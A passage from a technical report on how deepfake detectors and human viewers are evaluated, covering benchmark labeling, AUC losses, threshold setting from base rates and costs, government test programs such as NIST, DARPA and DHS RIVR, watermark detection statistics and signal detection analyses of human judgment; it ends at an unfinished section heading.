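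Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people can follow the same faulty rule. The team's guidelines treated crisp lips that matched the sound perfectly as evidence that a video was real, so a flawless lip-sync fake could be labeled genuine if nobody found its source. To label audio without a source as fake, labelers had to hear a sign of AI and get a "fake" result from at least two commercial detectors. This rule favors detectors that work like the ones used for labeling, which may partly explain why audio detectors did best.

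Chandra and colleagues ran three open detectors for each medium and compared the detectors' AUCs with those on the data their developers had originally used. They report average relative falls in AUC of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, but the study's table of scores gives a fall of about 41 percent for video.

| AUC | Open detectors, original test data (average) | Same detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 (average) | Best retrained detector | Best commercial detector |
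|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 or 0.56 | 0.90 |

The 45 percent fall in AUC understates how much the image detectors lost, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Their average lead over guessing fell from 0.47 to 0.04, a loss of more than nine tenths.

NIST's page on its deepfake track gives the same range, 45 to 50 percent, as the loss when detectors move into operational use. The figure appears to come from this study. If it does, the page overstates the finding, because Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on a collection of files and did not follow any detector in use.

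None of the 22 commercial detectors reached 90 percent accuracy. The researchers also retrained the open detectors on 60 percent of the set and tested them on the rest, to see whether newer training data would help. The video and audio detectors improved greatly. For images, the study gives two AUCs for the same retrained detector, 0.73 and 0.55. If 0.55 is correct, the best retrained image detector had an AUC of only 0.56.

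Leakage may also have improved the retrained detectors' results. The study does not mention keeping people or source videos separate between the training and test sets, so the same politician could appear in both. The detectors could also have relied on differences in length or resolution, since the fake videos averaged 60 seconds and the genuine ones 97, and their most common resolutions differed. A fairer test would use new videos, with the fake and genuine ones matched on these features.

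Future test sets should probably include videos in which only some of the faces are fake, and audio clips with background music, which anyone can add to a fake. Before retraining, detectors were 31 percent less accurate on such videos, and even retrained audio detectors were about 18 percent less accurate on clips with music.

### What the sets of 2026 add

DF26 confirms the fall with reliable labels, since the researchers made every fake themselves. Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a set of face swaps and talking faces, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on DF26.

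Old training data explains much of this. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on HunyuanVideo's videos of official statements alone and tested it on the other kinds of scene. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. On xAI's Grok Imagine, which was not in the training data, its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97, but on Kling 3.0 it stayed at about 0.70. Training on LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average to 0.72. New training data can help a great deal, but a developer has to test which data will help.

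Miyachi and Uys report more hopeful results, though they were testing a product of their own company, BitMind, which regularly retrains its detectors on fakes from a continuing competition. The April 2026 version had AUCs of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video on Deepfake-Eval-2024, slightly above the best commercial detectors in the original study. However, those detectors dated from December 2024, so BitMind had about 16 more months to learn about the generators of 2024. BitMind's detector also caught only 24 percent of the fake videos at a strict threshold.

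Their comparison of successive detector versions is better evidence for retraining. On fakes from generators that the oldest version had not trained on, AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. Later versions may have trained on those generators, so the gain shows that updates help, not that the detectors can handle unknown fakes. Together with DF26, it suggests that detector performance fell sharply on Deepfake-Eval-2024 more because the training data was old than because detection itself is limited.

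### NIST's invented faces

Consent restricts what testers can collect and share. Facebook could pay actors to take part, but an agency can't expect world leaders to agree to it. Under TrueMedia.org's terms, what users shared was not private, but the people in the recordings had not agreed to those terms. Chandra and colleagues let only verified researchers access their data until May 2027. Researchers can't lawfully build an ordinary test set of some of the worst material, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

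NIST's 2026 deepfake track avoids using real people by starting with highly realistic faces of people who don't exist. NIST selects difficult images and alters them to make detectors fail (adversarial attacks), using human judgments to keep the images realistic. It then swaps faces or bodies or changes the context. These edits make the track broader than the 2025 image pilot, which covered only wholly synthetic pictures.

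Face-verification software, which judges whether two pictures show the same person, then checks the results. NIST has not published the score needed to pass. A useful rule would require a swapped face to match the person it is meant to show and no longer match the person it replaced. Without such a check, a detector could get credit for catching swaps too poor to impersonate anyone.

Selecting hard images helps separate good detectors from very good ones, but the scores no longer estimate ordinary performance. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 fakes. If the tester keeps the 100 it missed and 100 that it caught, its true positive rate falls from 90 to 50 percent. A rival that misses different images would score higher, even if it were no better overall. Testers should therefore use several detectors to choose the hard images. NIST has not yet published the size of the set or any results.

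Invented faces also don't remove every privacy concern, because a generator may reproduce someone from its training data. Testers usually check for this by comparing synthetic faces with real ones, at a threshold where 0.1 percent of pairs of different people match by mistake. At that rate, comparing one invented face with 10,000 real people would produce about 10 matches by chance. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) found many matches even with real faces the generator had never used, so a match alone doesn't show that a generator copied anyone.

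Results for deepfakes of invented people may not apply to deepfakes of real people. When someone alters a genuine photograph, the new part sits next to traces left by the camera, and a detector can look for the mismatch. If the starting picture is synthetic, there may be no mismatch to find. The test set also needs real photographs as controls. If NIST used untouched synthetic faces as its "genuine" items, a detector that correctly identified them as AI-generated would be marked wrong. The test also can't measure detectors that compare a suspicious recording with genuine ones of the same person, because an invented minister has no past speeches.

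DF26 provides some indirect evidence. Its three open generators made videos either from the first frame of a real person's video or from a written description, which produces an invented person. The AUCs below are for GenD-PE, the best detector overall.

| Generator | From a real person's picture | Invented person |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.648 | 0.827 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.661 | 0.586 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.815 | 0.714 |

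The averages are almost identical, at about 0.71, but the gap for a single generator can be as large as 18 points, in either direction. The method of generation also differed, so the gaps may have little to do with whether the person exists. Even so, no simple correction would turn a score on invented people into a score on real ones. NIST could test directly how the two scores are related by applying the same manipulations to photographs of consenting volunteers and checking whether the detectors rank in the same order and have similar error rates.

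## Scoring deepfake detectors and choosing a threshold

A bank that screens thousands of video calls a day and a police examiner with one suspicious recording might buy the same detector, but they should use different thresholds. AUC doesn't help either of them choose a threshold.

Two detectors with an AUC of 0.90 can perform very differently in use. Detector A scores 90 percent of fakes above every genuine item and the other 10 percent below every genuine item, so an operator can catch 90 percent of fakes without any false alarms. Detector B scores every fake above the same 90 percent of genuine items and below the other 10 percent, so an operator can't catch any fakes without also flagging that 10 percent of genuine items.

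### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine items would be more accurate than any commercial detector that Chandra and colleagues tested on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Its alarms could still be nearly worthless. The share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate b, the share of fakes in the material the detector sees:

Share of alarms that are right = (b × true positive rate) / (b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

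If 100,000 recordings arrive and one in 1,000 is fake, the results at two false positive rates are as follows.

| | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged, of 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Genuine recordings flagged, of 99,900 | 4,995 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 2% | About 49% |

If half of the recordings were fake, as in many test sets, 95 percent of the alarms from the detector in the middle column would be correct. When a vendor quotes this figure from a balanced test, it therefore reflects the share of fakes in the test set as much as the quality of the detector.

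The right-hand column is optimistic, because a detector usually misses more fakes at a stricter threshold. If it caught only 40 percent of fakes at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 29 percent of its alarms would be right. So when testers report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, they should choose a false positive rate that is low and suits the intended use.

NIST's *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025) keeps the text pilot's false positive rate of 10 percent, which is far too high for screening rare fakes. If one item in 1,000 is fake, a detector that caught every fake at that rate would be right in only 1 percent of its alarms. The plan also uses the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine items wrongly flagged. The detector in the middle column is at that threshold, with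 an equal error rate of 5 percent. The equal error rate is convenient for comparing detectors, but the threshold that produces it is the right one to use only by coincidence.

Another of NIST's measures, partial AUC, is more useful here because it counts only the part of the curve up to a chosen false positive rate. NIST also requires each team to put its preferred threshold in the name of the file it submits. This would let NIST check whether a threshold the team chose on familiar images still works on new ones.

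Measuring a low false positive rate requires many genuine test items. A test with 200 genuine recordings would probably not distinguish a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.1 percent from one with a rate of 0.01 percent, because both would most likely produce no false alarms.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A detector that is right in only 2 percent of its alarms may still be worth using if false alarms are cheap. Suppose an analyst's check of a flagged recording costs $20 and each missed fake leads to a loss of $10,000. Catching the 95 fakes would save $950,000, while checking the 4,995 false alarms would cost about $100,000. But if each alarm automatically blocked a customer's payment, at a cost of $500 when the customer was genuine, the false alarms would cost about $2.5 million, more than the detector would save at that setting.

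To minimize the total cost, the operator should flag an item when the probability that it is fake exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fake)

For the $20 check, this is 20 / 10,020, or about 0.2 percent. For the blocked payment, it is 500 / 10,500, or about 4.8 percent.

The probability in this rule must reflect the base rate of fakes where the detector is used. If a detector is well calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of fakes and genuine items, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is fake. When there are 999 genuine items for every fake, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9 percent. At that base rate, the operator with the $20 check should flag items the detector scores above about 0.67, and the operator who blocks payments should flag only those it scores above about 0.98.

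Nobody can reliably estimate the harm of missing a fake video of a minister during a crisis, so an agency can instead set its threshold by how many recordings its analysts can check. If they can check 200 a day, it can choose the lowest threshold that produces about 200 alarms a day, then estimate how many fakes it would still miss. However it chooses the threshold, the agency has to revisit it when the base rate changes, for example if fakes surge before an election.

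### Letting a detector answer "cannot tell"

With two thresholds instead of one, a detector can label recordings with high scores fake and those with low scores genuine, and give no answer for those in between. Here are invented results for 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine recordings.

| Detector's answer | Fakes | Genuine recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 600 | 1 |
| Cannot tell | 350 | 199 |
| Genuine | 50 | 800 |

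The detector misclassifies 51 of the 1,451 recordings it labels, or 3.5 percent, but it leaves 27 percent of all recordings unlabeled. A developer could lower the error rate further just by widening the middle band of scores, where the detector gives no label, so a test report needs both figures.

The value of this detector depends on what happens to the recordings it leaves undecided. An agency that lets them through will miss 400 of the 1,000 fakes. If an agency receives 100,000 recordings, one in 1,000 of them fake, and sends the undecided ones to analysts, the analysts will have to check almost 20,000 genuine recordings to find about 35 more fakes. That is too much work for routine screening, but an examiner who handles a few recordings for court may accept many undecided results in exchange for very few false accusations.

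### Semantic Forensics and questions beyond real or fake

An investigator may want to know whether a recording is fake, which generator made it and what it was for. DARPA's Semantic Forensics program evaluated software that tries to answer these three questions, and called the tasks detection, attribution and characterization. In *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, Cassani and Bautista report both strengths and vulnerabilities across 111 evaluation tasks covering text, images, audio and video. They conclude that analysts need tools that explain their answers and take account of context.

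Attributing content to the model that generated it has more than two possible answers, so detection metrics such as AUC don't directly apply. In 2024, DARPA's *AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations* included a contest to match AI-generated images to known models. With 10 possible models, random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. But if one popular model made 60 percent of the test images, software that always named that model would be 60 percent accurate. A better metric calculates accuracy separately for each model and averages the results, so the same software would score 10 percent.

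A test of attribution should also include images from generators that the software was not trained to recognize, with "none of these" as the correct answer. Otherwise, the software can score well even if it always picks the most similar generator it was trained on. Even a correct answer identifies only the tool, which thousands of people may use.

Characterization is harder to score because intent leaves no definite trace in a file. The labels usually come from people, so testers first have to find out how far those people agree. Suppose two analysts each label 90 of 100 items harmless and 10 malicious. They would agree on 82 items by chance alone, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they actually agree on 85, a standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives

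(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Software that matched one analyst's labels would have learned that analyst's opinions, and there would be little reason to trust it on intent.

Another of DARPA's 2024 contests turned part of this problem into one with known answers. Participants had to determine whether synthetic talking-head videos were driven by the person shown or by someone else. Organizers can record who drove each video, so the labels are reliable. However, knowing who drove a video gives only a clue to whether it is authorized. A company may hire an actor to drive an avatar with the permission of the person it shows, and someone can use an avatar of their own face to lie.

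### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

Remote identity checks are useful for studying thresholds because every mistake either turns away a genuine customer or lets in an impostor. The Department of Homeland Security tests commercial systems for these checks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) and sets error limits in advance at two levels, a minimum standard and a stricter goal.

The 2025 rally had separate tracks for validating identity documents, matching a selfie to a document, and detecting "presentation attacks", in which someone holds a photo, mask or screen up to the camera. Detecting these attacks is often called a liveness check. Active systems require the user to do something, while passive ones work without the user's help. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part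 in the selfie track.

| Track in 2025 | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 7 | One met the target for accepting few fraudulent documents, and a different one met the goal for rejecting few genuine ones |
| Selfie matching | 16 | 10 met every minimum standard, and 5 met the goals |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 met at least the minimum standard for stopping attacks, and 2 met it for accepting genuine users |
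| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, and 8 met at least the minimum for accepting genuine users |

The document results come from Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, which judges none of the seven systems robust. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* is a vendor's more favorable account of its own product. It reports that Microblink's system rejected 3.15 percent of genuine documents and accepted 0.88 percent of fraudulent ones, and that no other vendor kept both of these rates and its system error rate under 10 percent. Both accounts could be right if the rally's targets were stricter than 10 percent.

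Selfie matching went best, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. One goal was a false match rate below 0.01 percent against impostors of similar demographic background. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* reports that only the company's system met this goal, and that it made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons with impostors of all kinds. Only about 2.7 million pairings of one volunteer's selfie with another's document are possible, so the comparisons probably reused the same people many times, which makes them weaker evidence than 8 million separate impostors would be.

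Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives error rates for three of the liveness systems.

| System | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| Unnamed vendor, active | About 6% | 0% | – |

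The times aren't directly comparable, because the passive figure is the software's running time and the active figure covers the user's whole transaction.

The unnamed system failed because it rejected more than the permitted 5 percent of genuine users, while Idemia's system met every minimum standard. Among 100,000 genuine users and 1,000 attackers, the unnamed system would turn away about 1,200 more genuine users than Idemia's but let in 33 fewer attackers. It would therefore be the better choice for anyone who considers letting in one attacker worse than turning away about 36 genuine users. The operators of a nuclear plant surely would, though a benefits office might not. A fixed limit makes systems easy to compare, but buyers should also look at each system's error rates.

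The three checks also compensate for one another less than it might seem. A fraudster who puts their own photo on a forged document will match that photo and is a live person, so only the document check can stop them. Someone using a stolen genuine document and a deepfake of its owner would pass a sound document check and has to beat only the other two. Multiplying the three error rates would make the combined system look much safer than it is against either attack.

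In *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, Singal (2026) reports that the department's RIVR-2 benchmarks cover deepfake detection as well as identity verification, selfie matching and presentation attacks. The deepfake benchmarks matter because a liveness test with masks and screens doesn't measure how well a system resists a fake video that reaches the app without passing through the camera. The department opened applications for its 2026 tests in September, including one for sharing deepfake data, according to Newsroom America.

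For RIVR-3, the department plans harder datasets, recurring tests and named results. Naming the systems would correct a bias in the 2025 results, for which the department anonymized the liveness systems. Successful vendors could identify themselves in announcements while the others stayed anonymous, so a buyer could not find out whether a particular product had failed.

### Britain's challenge and its evaluation framework

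Britain's Home Office tests people and tools together under time pressure. Its earlier Deepfake Detection Challenge gave participants about two million real and synthetic items to train on. It received 17 submissions, and a few went on to benchmark testing and user trials. Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge* reports that one lesson was the need for curated training data that reflects real cases.

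In January 2026, the UK government funded a four-day live event at Microsoft in London, where teams had to classify recordings as real, fake or partly manipulated. According to the government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, the scenarios covered victim identification, election security, organized crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* reports that 16 teams worked through five scenarios, each with its own dataset. The organizers released the datasets at different times to test how the teams adapted. The government counted more than 350 participants, while the Home Office unit that helped run the event counted more than 450.

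An event like this can reveal problems that a benchmark misses, such as a tool that takes too long to use in an emergency. But a team's result depends on the detector, the analysts and how well they work together, so an agency can't use it to determine the detector's false positive rate, which it needs to set a threshold.

The framework the UK government announced on February 5 is closer to a conventional evaluation. It will test detection tools on problems such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, find the gaps, and then set expectations for industry. Two weeks later, the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* named the Alan Turing Institute and several departments as partners, and said the results would set new standards for industry.

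Those standards will need different error limits for different uses, such as a platform screening every upload and a police officer checking a video they already have reason to suspect. The government estimates that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023, but calculating a base rate would also require a count of the genuine items they shared.

Andrea Simon of the End Violence Against Women Coalition welcomed the framework but said that victims should not have to find and report abuse themselves, and that platforms could do much more. Separately, 48 lawmakers wrote to the technology secretary about gaps in the law after the chatbot Grok reportedly produced three million sexualized images in 11 days. Better detectors would have done little about those images, because their harm didn't depend on anyone believing they were real. Detection can help a platform find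 such images, but the government would still have to decide what the platform must do with them.

### Testing a watermark detector

A watermark detector looks for a mark that the generator added, so it doesn't have to rely on flaws in the image. As of October, NIST had not published the plan for its 2026 image watermark challenge, but a contest by JPEG Trust, an image standards project, shows how such a test can work. Each system must hide a random sequence of 100 bits (zeros and ones) in an image and recover it after the organizers alter the image. The main measure of how well the watermark survives is the bit error rate, the share of bits recovered incorrectly.

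The tester must decide how many matching bits count as a watermark. If each bit read from an unmarked image is like a coin toss, about 50 of the 100 will match by chance, and the tester can calculate the false alarm rate from the number of matches required.

| Matching bits required | Wrong bits tolerated | Unmarked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | About 1 in 35 |
| 70 | 30 | About 1 in 25,000 |
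| 80 | 20 | About 1 in 1.8 billion |

Few deepfake detectors could approach the false alarm rates in the last two rows, which is the main attraction of watermarks. But the calculation depends on the coin-toss assumption, so testers should also run the watermark detector on a large number of real unmarked photographs. A detector that checks each image against a million different marks has a million chances to raise a false alarm, so at 80 matching bits its false alarm rate would rise to about 0.06 percent.

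Ordinary handling damages the mark. If compressing a photo flips 10 percent of the bits, about 90 will still match and the detector will find the mark at any of these settings. If cropping flips 35 percent, only about 65 will match, and the detector will usually miss the mark unless the operator accepts the false alarms in the first row. Testers should report the detection rate for each kind of alteration at one fixed false alarm rate.

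Cropping can make a labeling tool miss many AI images, whatever signal the tool uses. Meta AI's tool recognized 101 of 103 Meta AI images when they were whole but only 36 of 102 after cropping, according to a press release from AI or Not, a company that sells an image detector. The tool recognized 62 percent of the cropped portraits, food and objects, but 10 percent of the cropped landscapes and scenes. AI or Not has an interest in a competitor's failure, and its figures cover only AI images, so they don't show how often either company's tool flags genuine ones. A wider test should include several crop sizes and kinds of picture, because an average would have hidden the difference between portraits and landscapes.

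A stronger mark survives more handling but changes the image more. JPEG Trust measures this cost with FID and several comparisons between the marked image and the original. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for ordinary images is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared change in pixel value)

in decibels, where higher is better. Changing every pixel by 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 gives about 42 decibels, and changing every pixel by 8 gives about 30. PSNR treats a change in a clear sky like one in a patch of grass, although people notice the first much more easily. The contest therefore also uses measures designed to reflect what viewers can see.

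A single score that combines quality and detection can hide a failure in either one. In PAN's *Text Watermarking* contest, the overall score is the marked text's similarity to the original multiplied by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. A system that added no mark would have a similarity of 1 and, by guessing, a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it would score 0.5. A system with perfect detection but a similarity of 0.5 would get the same score. NIST could avoid this by publishing detection and quality separately, or by ranking detection only among systems that meet a minimum quality.

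Even an excellent watermark helps detect only fakes from generators that embed it. If 60 percent of fakes come from such generators and 90 percent of their watermarks survive, a detector that looks for the watermarks can find at most 54 percent of all fakes. The share will probably be lower among malicious fakes, because a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no watermark. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that an image is genuine. If a collection has 100 fake and 100 genuine images, and the detector finds 54 of the fakes with no false alarms, then 46 of the 146 images without a detected watermark are fake, or almost a third.

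## Measuring how well people tell deepfakes from real media

Most people who come across a deepfake have no detector or watermark reader, so they rely on their eyes and ears. To measure how well this works, researchers show volunteers a mix of genuine and fake items, usually half of each, and ask which are which. They usually report accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy depends both on how well people can tell fakes from genuine items and on how readily they say "fake".

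### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose a viewer labels 80 percent of fakes as fake, but also labels 70 percent of genuine items as fake. The viewer is right about only 30 percent of the genuine items, so overall accuracy is 55 percent in a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine items. The 80 percent score on fakes comes mostly from a tendency to answer "fake".

Signal detection theory separates the habit from the skill. It assumes that every item gives the viewer an impression of how fake it is. These impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for genuine items and one for fakes, and the viewer says "fake" whenever an impression passes a personal cutoff. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

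d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. This viewer's z values are 0.84 and 0.52, so d′ is the difference, about 0.32. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A viewer with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer would get 69 percent right.

The criterion, c, measures a person's leaning toward answering "fake" or "real". It is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, so a negative c means a tendency to say "fake".

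| Viewer | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | Accuracy, half fake | Accuracy, one in ten fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80% | 70% | 55% | 35% | 0.32 | −0.68 |
| Neutral | 56% | 44% | 56% | 56% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Trusting | 30% | 20% | 55% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The three viewers are equally skilled, but the suspicious one would score by far the highest on a test that contained only fakes and the lowest on a test with few fakes.

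### How the design changes the score

Results depend on what researchers tell participants and what they ask them. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both came from the same speaker, without mentioning AI. The typical listener judged a real voice and its clone to be the same speaker in 83 percent of pairs, compared with 11 percent for two similar-sounding people. Another 300 listeners knew that some voices were AI-generated and had to identify them. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices. The warning alone doesn't explain the gap between the two tests, because the question also changed. The unwarned test is closer to the situation of a clerk who answers a call and wonders only whether the caller is really the minister.

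The quality of the fakes affects how people judge real media. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used the same 40 human recordings in two experiments with 50 listeners each. Listeners judged these recordings to be human 81 percent of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices, but 62 percent of the time when they were clones of real people.

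Barrington and colleagues' listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Yet *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which neither replaying a clip nor spending more time on the task made a significant difference. Perhaps people benefit from hearing more speech but not from spending more time on the same clip.

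The device people use probably also affects their accuracy, although online studies usually let them use their own. In one video experiment, accuracy rose from about 67 percent when faces were small in the frame to 87 percent when they were large, so people may miss faults on a phone screen that they would see on a monitor.

Incentives should mainly affect the criterion, meaning how readily people answer "fake". Barrington and colleagues paid everyone $5 regardless of their answers. A bonus for each fake caught would encourage people to say "fake" more often, while a clerk who fears delaying a real minister's payment has a reason to say it less often.

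Finally, researchers can show a fake and a genuine item side by side and ask which is fake. The viewer only has to compare the two, so their personal cutoff doesn't affect the result, and the expected accuracy equals the AUC. With a d′ of 0.32, that is about 59 percent, so the suspicious viewer would score four points higher without being any more skilled. Researchers can also show more than two items, which makes a correct guess less likely. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6 percent of participants picked the one fake out of five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

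### Results for images, voices and video

The best-known security study comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 1,276 people could tell real from fake images, audio, silent video and video with sound. According to CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, the participants were North Americans aged 18 to 85, and all the fakes were made with publicly available tools.

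The broadest summary is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, covers 86,155 participants. The table gives its 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Medium | CSIS accuracy | Meta-analysis accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 49% | 53% (42 to 65) |
| Audio | 54% | 62% (38 to 83) |
| Video | 51% silent, 55% with sound | 57% (48 to 67) |
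| Text | Not tested | 52% (37 to 66) |
| All | 51.2% | 55.5% (49 to 62) |

The preprint concludes that people perform at chance level, but its interval reaches 62 percent, so the combined studies are consistent with guessing without establishing it. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still faces and found accuracy of 56.1 percent, above chance. The difference between 50 and 56 percent hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a profile photo.

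An average also obscures large differences between fakes. Only 10.7 percent of participants in the CSIS study recognized the most convincing synthetic image, while CSIS notes that people can still spot cruder fakes. Participants did worse with foreign languages, and older participants did worse than younger ones, especially with audio. Knowing more about synthetic media made no significant difference.

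The largest recent study of voice deepfakes used an online game. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players and compared them with results from a 2021 version of the game. Players caught 71.2 percent of fakes, about the same as the 72.9 percent caught in 2021. But they recognized only 64.1 percent of genuine clips, down from 72.7 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious, rather than worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

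Signal detection analysis suggests that players became worse at telling fakes from genuine speech. The combined figures give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish the two, of 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026. Players also leaned slightly more toward answering "fake", which kept the share of fakes they caught almost level. The cause is uncertain, because the 2026 game drew its genuine clips from different collections, and Lavan and colleagues' experiments show that better fakes alone can make people doubt genuine voices. The newer fakes came from 138 systems instead of 13. Players caught only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services, which a fraudster can easily rent.

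Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested 22 participants on the openings of scam calls, read by AI voices and by people. Participants averaged 37.5 percent accuracy. The researchers also report a d′ near zero, which doesn't fit that accuracy, because a d′ of zero gives 50 percent in a balanced test. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general.

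Results for video vary more. In Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim's *Synthetic Realities* (2026), people correctly classified 60 percent of 36 clips, half of them made by generators such as Google's Veo 3, and often mistook real nature scenes for AI-generated ones. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether a speaker was the person named and were right 81 percent of the time. That task lets viewers use what they know about the person, which they can't do with a nature scene.

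In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 2,203 students on still faces and 1,901 on videos from Facebook's 2020 deepfake challenge. They also ran detectors on the same items. The table compares their results with those for voices. Its d′ values are calculated from the overall rates.

| Test | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
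| Voice game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| Barrington's clones, warned listeners | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 |
| Lavan's clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Students, still faces | 31% | 33% | −0.06 |
| Students, videos | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Detector, the same videos | 83% | 86% | −0.13 |

The detector in the last row caught more fakes than any group of people in the table, but only because it labeled nearly everything fake.

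None of these experiments put people in a live call with a deepfake. This gap matters because a person on a live call can ask questions but has less time to think. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes a test with real-time face swaps, but it measured whether software could expose them by giving the caller prompts to follow. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, but their evidence comes from recordings, and they didn't test whether this helps during a call.

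### People and detectors on the same items

On still faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' best detector was 97 percent accurate, compared with 49 percent for the students. On video, the students did better, at 63 percent compared with 49 percent for the best detector. The researchers chose image detectors known to work on fakes from the type of generator they used, but the video detectors had not trained on Facebook's videos, so the results don't show that machines are better with images and people with video.

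*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) made a broader comparison, with 200 people and 95 research detectors. One set of 1,000 videos came from DF40, a standard benchmark. For the other set, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking coffee, and the researchers swapped faces in half of the videos. The finding that larger faces helped viewers also comes from this experiment.

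| Accuracy | DF40 | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74% | 78% |
| One detector, on average | 61% | 54% |
| People combined, about six per video | 89% | 93% |
| Detectors combined | 87% | 61% |
| People and detectors combined | 94% | 92% |

An agency would buy the best detector it could find, so the average in the second row slightly understates how well machines could do. But on the home videos, nearly all the detectors performed close to chance, so choosing a better one would have helped little. Combining several people's judgments improved results greatly on both sets. Adding the detectors' judgments helped further on DF40, where the detectors worked well, but not on the home videos.

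Postiglione and colleagues also counted confident mistakes, in which the estimated probability was off by more than 0.7. The combined system made none, compared with 1 to 2 percent for groups of people. People's confident mistakes were mostly fakes they took for real, while the detectors' were all genuine videos they called fake, so the two can correct each other. But part of the improvement comes simply from averaging, which can make a wrong answer less confident without making it right. If people give a genuine video a 0.9 chance of being fake and the detectors give it 0.45, the average of 0.675 is still wrong but no longer counts as a confident mistake.

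The researchers averaged the scores after people had answered. An analyst who sees a detector's score before deciding may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, so an agency needs to test that arrangement separately.

### Training and warnings

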